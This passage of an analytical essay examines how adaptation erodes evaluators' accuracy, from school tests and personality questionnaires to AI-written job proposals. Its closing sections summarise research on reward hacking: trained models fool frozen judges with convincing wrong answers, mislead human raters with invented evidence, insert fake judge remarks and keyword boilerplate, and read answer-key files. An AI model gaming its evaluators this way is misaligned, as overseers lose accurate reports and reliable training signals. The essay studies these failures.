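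With this discount applied, state results predict the true change on NAEP with a typical error of 0.025. NAEP's own figures have a larger error, 0.046, because NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. An inflated measure can therefore still be useful to someone who knows how far to discount it. The state results don't add much, though, since assuming every state changed by the average amount would give an error of about 0.032.

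Accountability pressure can also raise scores on low-stakes tests. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law of 2002, states had to test pupils every year and judge schools by the results, but each state set its own pass mark. A study summarised by Columbia Business School compared schools that were close to failing in their own state with similar schools that would have been safe, or certain to fail, under another state's rules. The pressure had either no effect or a positive one on pupils' gains in low-stakes reading, maths and science exams. This design is better than a simple comparison of trends because it separates the effect of pressure from other differences between states. The low-stakes results are evidence of real learning, but scores on the state tests may still have risen by more than pupils learned.

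### Personality tests for employees and applicants

Employers face a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Test developers often give the questionnaire to current employees, ask supervisors to rate the same people's work, and report how well the scores correlate with the ratings. Employers then give the questionnaire to applicants, who have much more to gain from a flattering answer to an item like "I always finish what I start".

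*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern changed with the job, which suggests people exaggerate the traits they think the employer wants. The differences were smaller than in experiments where researchers tell people to fake.

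Applicants and non-applicants are different people, so some of the difference between their scores may be real. Studies that test the same person twice avoid this problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combined 20 of them and found that people described themselves more favourably when applying for a job than when little was at stake. The size of the difference depended on which test came first. In *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to answer the same questions again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how large a change the researchers counted. If that is typical, faking raises some applicants' scores more than others' and must change their ranking to some extent.

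### Whether faking spoils the prediction

Psychologists disagree about whether these changes in ranking matter for predicting job performance. The best recent evidence is *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022), which pooled 102 correlations between conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings, covering 23,305 people.

| Who took the test | When supervisors rated them | Number of correlations | Average correlation | 95% interval |
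|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | At the same time | 77 | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Employees | Later | 15 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Applicants | Later | 9 | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.22 |

The differences could all be chance. Among studies that waited before collecting ratings, applicants' answers predicted performance no worse than employees' answers did, but this comparison has little power to detect harm from faking. Suppose employees' honest scores correlate with performance at 0.18, and applicants inflate theirs by varying amounts unrelated to how well they work. If those amounts have a standard deviation half that of the honest scores, the correlation falls only to 0.18/√1.25, or 0.16. Nine studies are too few to distinguish that from no effect. Even if faking varied as much as honest scores do, the correlation would be 0.13, still inside the interval for applicants.

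The raw figures may also be biased in either direction. Supervisors can rate only the applicants who got the job, which lowers the correlation. Only three studies reported what share of applicants the employer hired, so Watrin and colleagues couldn't correct for this. They also suspect that companies selling personality tests withhold unfavourable results, which would raise the published average. Only about 12% of the studies they found tested real applicants and measured their performance later, although this is how employers use the tests.

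A stable correlation could also hide a change in what the test measures. In experiments that tell people to fake, the same people's honest and faked scores sometimes correlate at less than 0.5. Watrin and colleagues point to research suggesting that successful faking depends partly on working out what the employer wants. People who are good at this tend to be more intelligent and better at dealing with others, and both qualities help at work. As in Spence's model, faked scores may then carry some information about quality, even if they no longer mainly measure conscientiousness.

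An employer who uses only a personality test might not care why it works, but the reason matters to the many employers who also give applicants an ability test. Among employees, conscientiousness scores have little to do with intelligence, so they add information. Some evidence suggests that the two are more closely related when people fake. The personality test would then partly measure the same thing as the ability test, and would add less to the decision than its correlation with performance suggests. Watrin and colleagues couldn't estimate how much less, because none of the studies that followed real applicants had measured both conscientiousness and intelligence.

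## What happened when writing a good application became cheap

Giving a flattering answer on a personality questionnaire has never taken long. Writing a letter for a specific job used to take longer, because the applicant had to read the advertisement and think about it. Language models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, now do most of that work. Applicants therefore need less effort to make an application look good, while the rewards for a good one have stayed much the same.

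Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $2, and writing it takes $1 worth of a strong candidate's time but $3 worth of a weak candidate's. Only strong candidates will tailor their letters, so employers can identify them by their letters. If software cuts these costs to 10 and 30 cents, everyone will tailor their letters, and employers can no longer use them to tell strong candidates from weak ones. Tailoring is still harder for weak candidates, as in Spence's model, but it now costs them less than they gain. Strong candidates might separate themselves again by writing even better letters, but there is a limit to how well a letter can fit an advertisement.

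### Two minutes of writing

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this prediction on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, graded how well each proposal fitted its job post, giving 0 to 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions were about fit, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The fit questions counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero on them. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades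 matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. When the same worker spent longer, the proposal usually fitted the job post better. Among workers who got the job, those with better-fitting proposals were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Much of this link disappeared when Galdin and Silbert adjusted for time spent. The proposal therefore seems to have been useful mainly as evidence of effort, which employers couldn't see directly.

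They then estimated how fit and price affected a worker's chance of getting the job, among applications the employer had probably read. An extra point of fit raised a worker's appeal by 0.0967 in the model's units and an extra dollar of price lowered it by 0.0105, so a point of fit was worth about $9.20 to employers. Employers valued the answers to the five fit questions but showed no clear willingness to pay for general quality.

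### The same score after language models

The table compares jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after 26 March 2024, nearly a year after the platform introduced its own writing tool.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of fit scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value to employers of one more point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Value to employers of one more standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
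| Rise in five-star completions per point, among workers hired | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 points (could be chance) |

Proposal scores spread out rather than converging, so the value of a standard deviation in score fell by less than the value of a point (42%, compared with nearly two-thirds). Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that applicants spent more time on tended to score lower.

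Workers who spent more time on an application were still more likely to do the job well. Doubling the time spent was associated with a rise in five-star completions of about 3.5 percentage points before ChatGPT and 3.2 points in 2024. But employers could no longer identify these workers from the text of their applications.

The completion figures are the closest thing in these data to a measure of accuracy, but they cover only people who got the job. Before ChatGPT, someone hired despite a poor proposal probably had some other strength, which would make fit look less useful than it was. That bias should have shrunk as employers came to care less about fit, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger than the table suggests. But even before ChatGPT, the fit score alone explained only about 1% of the variation in five-star completions among hired workers.

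A language model may also score text written by another language model too highly. If so, part of the decline comes from the researchers' scoring rather than from a change in what employers could learn by reading.

### A simulated market without the signal

The observed changes don't show who would have got the jobs if nothing but the cost of writing had changed. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability a and a cost c of doing the job, and chooses a price b and an effort e to maximise

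P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2·exp(a)),

where P is the chance of getting the job. The last term is the burden of writing, which is lighter for abler workers. If P′ is how much a little more effort raises that chance, the best effort is

e = exp(a) × (b − c) × P′.

Galdin and Silbert observed prices and effort, estimated P from employers' choices, and used all three to infer each worker's cost and ability. They then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals and can judge workers only by their prices, reputation and other visible characteristics.

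In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they struggle to compete on price. Workers with both high ability and high costs lose the most, with 24% fewer hires. The average winning price falls by 5%, and workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus. Employers come out slightly ahead because the lower prices outweigh the drop in worker ability.

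These figures depend much more on assumptions than the ones in the table. Nobody measured ability. The model estimates it from effort, which also produces the fit score, so the estimated correlation of 0.55 between fit and ability partly follows from the model's assumptions. The simulation also removes the signal entirely, whereas employers in 2024 still valued a standard deviation of fit at about $15. Average winning prices did fall in the real market, from $113 to $108, but applicants' average asking price fell by about the same proportion and the number of applications per job doubled, so the fall in winning prices can't confirm the model.

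### The platform's own writing tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform over a shorter period, January to September 2023. That April, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote a proposal from the job post in one click. Workers needed a paid membership, starting at about $9 a month, to use it, and employers couldn't see who had access or which proposals came from the tool. After the launch, workers used it for about 17% of applications in the two job categories studied.

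Cui and colleagues measured how well a proposal fit a job post by the overlap in their wording, giving rarer words more weight. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, subtracting the change among workers without access from the change among workers with it. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a seasonal fall in demand.

Access raised fit by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.36. Access also raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 0.43 percentage points from a base of 7%. The implied increase for applications that used the tool is 3.6 points. The callback estimates are only about twice their standard errors, and the effect faded after two months. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to be useful.

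The callback result may also partly reflect the use of GPT-4, a more capable model than the original ChatGPT. OpenAI released it five weeks before the tool launched, and workers who paid for membership may have been more likely to use it. Cui and colleagues adjust for this by assuming that any difference between the groups had settled within a month. The adjustment halves the estimated effect of access, from 0.87 points to 0.43, and five weeks of data is too little to test the assumption properly.

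The workers also competed with one another, and those with access to the tool sent 85% of all applications. If the number of callbacks were fixed, the tool could only shift them between the groups, and a difference of 0.43 points would consist of a gain of about 0.06 for workers with access and a loss of about 0.37 for the rest. This is an extreme case, since employers can message as many applicants as they like, but the tool's benefit could be much smaller than the estimate.

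Workers whose earlier proposals were less tailored gained the most in fit. Cui and colleagues report that the best writers gained 27% less than the weakest. But if they standardised writing ability as they describe, 27% is how much less a writer one standard deviation above average gained than an average writer, so their coefficients imply a larger gap between the best and the weakest.

Across the whole market, they report that the correlation between fit and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation between fit and offers by 79%. These figures are actually declines in the slope, which is how much the chance of a callback or offer rises with each unit of fit. The correlations themselves probably fell less, because fit scores became more spread out.

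The tool alone probably can't explain the whole fall. If 17% of proposals, chosen without regard to ability, gain 1.36 standard deviations, the variance of fit rises by 0.17 × 0.83 × 1.36², or about 26%, which would lower the slope by about 21%. Weak writers' larger gains, the use of other AI tools and growing distrust among employers could all have contributed to the rest.

Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews when choosing whom to message, which favours established workers over newcomers. The share of jobs that employers filled didn't noticeably change.

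Most workers sent what the tool produced, over three-quarters of them within a minute. When the same worker spent an extra three and a half minutes editing, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.6%. This may be because workers spent longer on jobs that suited them. But Galdin and Silbert found that extra editing time lowered the fit score of AI-written proposals, so employers may have been responding to something in the edited text that the fit score doesn't measure or even penalises.

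*Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University study accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the better letters didn't bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight.

### Who gains most from cheap writing

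Weak writers gained most on Freelancer.com, but they may not elsewhere. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of effort, expertise, the boost from AI and luck. Everyone in the model makes the same effort, so effort doesn't affect the ranking. The boost therefore affects accuracy as gaming does on the essay test, and its effect depends on C, the covariance between expertise and the boost.

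Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model with variances of 1 for expertise and luck and 2 for the boost. Without AI, the correlation between pitch and expertise is then 0.71. With AI, it is

(1 + C) / √(4 + 2C).

The table gives this correlation for several values of C.

| Covariance of expertise and boost (C) | Correlation of pitch and expertise |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 0.71 |
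| 1 | 0.82 |

As with gaming, a boost unrelated to expertise lowers accuracy. Accuracy improves if experts gain much more than others. In principle, it could also improve if experts gained far less, because employers would learn that the worst pitches came from the best people. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely. With these variances it is impossible, because C would have to be below −1.62 and its minimum is −1.41.

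They then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared their judgements with the writers' backgrounds. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. If these are squared errors, as in the model, and pitches had correlated with expertise at 0.5, the correlation would fall to between 0.43 and 0.47. Evaluators also became 6% to 9% more willing to pay for other evidence, such as background checks.

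The estimated covariance was slightly negative (−0.012, p = 0.072), so weaker candidates may have gained a little more. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained significantly more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers could use ChatGPT. Perhaps limited English had hidden what the experts knew. This result deserves more caution than the overall average because it covers only one subgroup, but it shows that easier writing can make evaluation more accurate.

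The kind of task may matter as much as who is writing. The journal version of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes an informal demonstration in which a trained artist and a novice each made pictures with and without an AI image generator. About 3,000 people rated the results, and the AI helped the artist more. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but Cowgill gave a plausible general reason in a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, also titled *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. Many tests have a maximum score that strong candidates already nearly reach, so only weak candidates have much room to improve. An open-ended assignment, on which experts can keep improving with better tools, might separate people more clearly than a cover letter.

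### Three changes at once

Employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay less for fit in 2024 than in earlier years. This could be because applicants wrote differently, different people applied, or employers trusted proposals less. Galdin and Silbert's comparison of the two periods can't fully separate these explanations.

Applicants certainly wrote differently. The same workers' fit scores held steady until April 2023, then jumped when the platform introduced its tool. But the pool of applicants also changed. The average job attracted 29 applications in the period before ChatGPT's release and 63 in the period after, and the share from people who had never won a job on the platform rose from 13% to 21%. If newcomers' proposals had always predicted their work less well, accuracy would have fallen even without any change in how people wrote.

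Changes in the applicant pool are unlikely to explain all of the decline that Cui and colleagues found. The slope between fit and callbacks fell within months, even when they compared different proposals by the same worker. Cowgill and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling access to ChatGPT themselves, so their experiment is the best evidence that applicants' use of AI can reduce accuracy. But Cui and colleagues point out that evaluators in an earlier version of that experiment knew whether applicants had used AI, which employers on Freelancer.com couldn't know.

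Employers may have begun to distrust well-fitted applications before most applicants changed how they wrote them. Before ChatGPT, three extra points of fit went with a 30% to 40% higher chance of getting the job. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release, months before average fit scores rose, and fell to about 10% after the platform's tool arrived. Some applicants may already have been using ChatGPT without raising the average, so the timing suggests early distrust but doesn't prove it.

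The amount employers will pay for a signal therefore doesn't measure its accuracy. They can distrust a letter that is still informative, or keep paying for letters after they stop being informative. In the Tilburg experiments, recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't tell which proposals were written by people, so when they gave less weight to proposals that fit the job well, they also penalised workers who had written their own.

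## AI systems trained against a fixed judge

AI developers use language models to score another model's answers during training. This takes less work because nobody has to write an answer key. The scoring model is often a *frozen judge*, meaning that training never updates it.

Training an AI system against a fixed judge allows a cleaner test of how adaptation affects the judge's accuracy than most studies of employees or schools. The judge stays the same, and no new applicants can join the pool. If researchers use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge, they can track its accuracy throughout training.

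### How training adapts to the judge

In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, say eight, and the judge scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers scoring above the average of the eight become more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this with new questions, often for hundreds of steps.

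Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the judge accepts 20% of the time, and gives a wrong answer that the judge rejects 50% of the time. If training makes all accepted answers more frequent by the same factor until the rejected ones disappear, 60% of answers will be right and 40% wrong. On a harder question, where only 2% of answers start out right and 20% are wrong but accepted, the same training produces 9% right answers and 91% wrong ones.

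Training against a fixed judge makes wrong answers that happen to score well more common, even without any knowledge of the judge or intent to fool it.

A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that training did harm. On the first question, the rate rises from 29% to 100%, yet the answers' accuracy doubles. To judge the training, researchers also have to measure how often the answers are right.

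In real training, the same parameters produce the answers to every question, so traits that the accepted answers share, such as a confident tone, also appear in answers to new questions. Accuracy can fall if these traits displace careful working. In Wang and Huang's model, effort shifts in a similar way toward the qualities that an evaluation covers.

### Two earlier results

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2022, measured what happens to the true goal as training continues. Human ratings were expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people, and the researchers called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained a language model against one of the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. It roughly followed the formula

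gold score = d × (α − β·log d),

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the whole gain has disappeared where log d = α/β. The peak therefore comes at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which training has achieved nothing. Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so training could go further before it did harm. A developer would like to stop at the peak, but finding it requires the gold score, which developers usually don't have.

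Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training also makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to imitate human ratings and then training a language model against it. The researchers asked people to check answers from before and after training, and measured how often they judged a wrong answer to be correct on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. For questions about a long text, this false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For computer programs, where the training reward was passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Training barely changed the share of answers that were correct.

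The raters, who had taken no part in the training, had only three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. But they earned more for correct verdicts and spent about as long on the newer outputs as on the older ones. They accepted wrong text answers because these contained invented or selectively quoted evidence and more consistent arguments. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed the simple tests that raters wrote to check them. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, more answers were right, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

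### School maths without an answer key

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tracked the accuracy of several frozen judges during training. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a public collection of school maths problems. The judges were also language models, most of them larger than the model being trained. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

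Wang ran each of the 12 pairings of a model with a judge two to four times. The table shows three of the judges, with 7, 3 and 1.5 billion (B) parameters. It compares the start of training with step 150 on 200 problems that Wang kept out of training.

| Judge | Smaller model: accepted | Smaller model: right | Larger model: accepted | Larger model: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
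| Qwen 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pairing's average ever rose more than four percentage points above its starting level. With 200 problems, the margin of error is too wide to rule out small gains in accuracy.

To check whether these small models could have learned more in 150 steps, Wang repeated the training with a *gold reward*, which depended on whether the answer was actually right. The larger model's accuracy on 500 problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved when trained against them. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges. However, the judges do explain its fall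 from 33% to 9%, because it still scored 32% at step 150 with the gold reward.

In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of right training answers rose early before falling back, which could be mistaken for learning. During training, a model picks each word partly at random, which causes mistakes, whereas the 200-problem test took the most likely word every time. In the pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly made the random answers more like the ones the model already gave in the test. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger model's accuracy rose by 23 percentage points on its random answers but by only 3.5 points on the test, a gain that could be chance. The gold reward had the same early effect, so the early rise isn't a sign of gaming.

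The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. In one, the model correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 such answers and found that the most common errors were a wrong plan (127 answers) and a slip in arithmetic (54). The accepted wrong answers weren't especially long, and those accepted by the 3B judge were shorter on average than the wrong answers it rejected.

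Wang reread 300 accepted answers and found 17 right answers that the automatic check had marked wrong. Most of these mistakes came from one pairing, so they can't explain the general pattern.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Before training, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of the model's right answers. Suppose that a quarter of the smaller model's answers are right and that the 3B judge keeps accepting 80% of those. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 200 right ones. At the start, its false positive rate is 0.27, so it also accepts about 199 of the 750 wrong ones, and 50% of the answers it accepts are right. In steps 101–150, the false positive rate is 0.86, so it accepts 645 wrong answers, and only 24% of the answers it accepts are right.

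The table repeats the calculation for the other two judges.

| Judge of the smaller model | False positive rate, start | False positive rate, steps 101–150 | Accepted answers that are right, start | Accepted answers that are right, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 37% | 21% |

By this calculation, the best of the three judges is about as informative after training as the worst was before training. With the two smaller judges, an accepted answer is less likely to be right after training than one picked at random.

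Both assumptions are rough. Under the 3B judge, the share of training answers that were correct began at 24% and peaked at 39%. The judge probably accepted a larger share of the correct answers as training went on, but even if it accepted all of them, only 28% of accepted answers would be correct.

### Does initial accuracy predict the damage?

A developer choosing a judge would like to know in advance how well it will hold up. Wang measured the depth of the damage by how much of the available room the false positive rate had used up:

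depth = (later rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate).

For the 3B judge and the smaller model, this is about 0.8. Across the 12 pairings, depth was generally lower for judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training (rank correlation with AUC of −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is too narrow because it treats the pairings as independent, although they share judges and models.

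Judges that began with nearly the same AUC could end up very different. On the smaller model's answers, Qwen 3B and Meta's Llama 8B both began at 0.84, but their depths were 0.82 and 0.67. On the larger model's answers, two other judges began at 0.70 and ended at 0.80 and 0.98. A higher AUC is a reason to prefer a judge, but it is a poor guide to how accurate that judge will be by the end.

Wang also looked for a better predictor, using eight of the pairings to compare several measures taken before training. Wang chose one based on how steeply the chance of being right rises with the judge's score, then fixed the prediction formula before training the smaller model against three new judges. The chosen measure ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ranked all three correctly. This blind test was inconclusive because random guessing would rank three judges perfectly one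 time in six.

A judge may not be safe just because it is much more capable than the model it scores. Wang compared the smaller model under the 3B judge with the larger model under the 7B judge. The 3B judge had the bigger lead over its model, but it reached a depth of 0.5 about three and a half times sooner. The judge's quality seems to have mattered more than its lead here, although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two properly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had likewise found that two models of different sizes exploited a reward model to a similar extent.

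Wang's evidence comes from small models, one kind of task and a judge that answers without reasoning first. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction. Wang chose the measure of depth after seeing some of the results, and later added the correlation with AUC and the analysis of the models' accuracy.

### Errors that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a model judged its own answers. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, graded its answers without an answer key, and trained on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. On the test problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance stayed level and accuracy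 rose by three percentage points.

The judge was the same model that was being trained, so it might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original version grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

They also raised the false positive rates of judges that weren't used in training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. Requiring three judges from different families to agree didn't solve the problem, because they tended to accept the same mistakes. When Zhou used their joint verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Earlier studies that Zhou cites found that combining reward models reduces this kind of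 gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

In Wang's experiments, errors carried over less readily from one judge to another. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the 3B and 7B judges fooled it to some extent. A second judge may therefore catch mistakes that exploit a weakness specific to the first, but offers less protection against mistakes that most models would miss.

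The damage also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, acceptance rose clearly in only three runs. A single successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning. A judge can overrate a model only by accepting its wrong answers, so the gap between the share of answers it accepts and the share that are right can't be larger than the share that are wrong. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time at the start, which limited the gap to 16 points. After training, the gap was about nine points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, which matters to anyone relying on it to catch individual mistakes.

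Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one worked much better than the other changes. It cut the false positive rate to about 1%, while telling the judge to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%. When Zhou trained a model against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This judge is close to an answer key, since it solves 93% of the problems itself. The method needs a judge that can do the task and an answer short enough to match exactly, so it wouldn't help much with essays or legal advice.

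### A stronger model and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model was slightly worse at the problems than its judge at first, but soon overtook it.

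The model's accuracy on new problems first rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the scores the judge gave kept rising and its verdicts became less closely related to the truth. Training on the right answers instead brought accuracy to 77.3%. A similar early improvement under the judge occurred in the OpenAI experiments, but not in Wang's models.

Some of the model's tricks were also cruder than those in Wang's study. It began adding remarks that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

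Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then reached 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards. But the critic also had an incentive to game the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every case by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations.

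The problems in this study also had definite answers, and its judge never changed. Developers can retrain a judge on the model's latest mistakes, which might restore the judge's accuracy for a time. The model could then adapt to the new judge, just as applicants could adapt to a refitted pass mark. Retraining also requires someone to label the mistakes correctly, and Wen and colleagues' raters were worst at recognising mistakes from the trained models.

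### Rewriting the instructions

A system can adapt to a judge even when its parameters don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that followed written instructions to review contracts and code. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the software kept the versions that scored well.

For some contract reviews, a judge checked whether the agent's explanation of a faulty clause matched a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of these keywords, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports that the agent became no better at identifying faulty clauses, so the increase came entirely from gaming the judge. The evidence is one practitioner's account of their own systems. Each test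 had between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run.

Another incident involved unreadable output rather than a judge's preferences. The system was meant to bring an AI's ratings of code closer to reference scores based on expert ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. One rewrite of the AI's instructions accidentally replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the AI's replies, so it recorded a 3 for everything. Because the original ratings had been too generous, a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores on average. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions.

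In early tests, some agents could also open files containing the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68% without file access. Wahi noticed because one case had a faulty answer key that treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would have reported. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can expose copied answers, but it wouldn't have caught the agent that used keywords the judge scored highly, because that agent was still reviewing the contracts itself.

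## Estimating accuracy for use with consequences

Suppose the consulting firm's trial found a static correlation of 0.5 between essay grades and later job ratings. Before relying on that figure to choose applicants, the firm should estimate whether the correlation might rise or fall, and by how much, then test that estimate on people who want the job.

### Which way the figure is likely to move

A test's accuracy often falls when applicants adapt to it, but it can also rise, so a static figure is not an upper limit.

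How much accuracy can change depends on how difficult or expensive it is for applicants to raise their grades. If doing so isn't worth it to them, they won't bother, and the accuracy estimate should carry over as long as the same kinds of people apply. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends mostly on whether the best candidates gain most, as they did among one group of writers in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. It also matters whether the effort that raises a grade makes people better at the job, because they then deserve part of the increase.

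Even if we know how much people will game, the evaluator's accuracy could still fall within a wide range. In the earlier example with a static correlation of 0.89, the same spread of gaming could lower the correlation to 0.71 or raise it to 0.95, depending on who games most.

The firm could narrow this range before hiring anyone. It already has job ratings for the 300 staff, so it could ask them all to write a second essay and offer a random half a bonus for every point they gain. If grades in the bonus group follow job ratings less closely than in the other half, gaming is making the grades less accurate. The Kenyan phone study similarly used random payments to measure manipulation costs. Staff would have less time and less reason to prepare than real applicants, so the experiment would probably understate the loss of accuracy.

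### Pilots, audits and later records

The most direct check is to use the essay in hiring on a small scale and see how well the new analysts do the job. The firm would have to include some people who failed, chosen at random, to find out what the test got wrong about them. With the 300 staff as a baseline, it would need job ratings for about 1,070 analysts, hired regardless of grade, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.35. About 50 would be enough to detect a fall to 0.1, so a pilot of ordinary size can rule out a collapse in accuracy but could easily miss a moderate loss.

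Pilots also tend to end before applicants have learned much about the test. The Kenyan teachers' exam gains were larger in the second year than in the first. Companies also have little reason to sell coaching for a test that only 50 people take.

An audit gives a quicker answer. The firm could ask a random sample of applicants to write a second essay on an unfamiliar kind of problem and promise that this essay won't affect their chances. It would also need both essays from some existing staff, to know how closely the grades agree when neither essay counts. If the grades agree much less among applicants, the essay that counts has probably become less accurate. Audits of school tests work the same way and have the same weaknesses, since people may try less hard on a test that doesn't count and the two tests may cover different content. The sample has to be random because applicants who have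 memorised their phrases are unlikely to volunteer.

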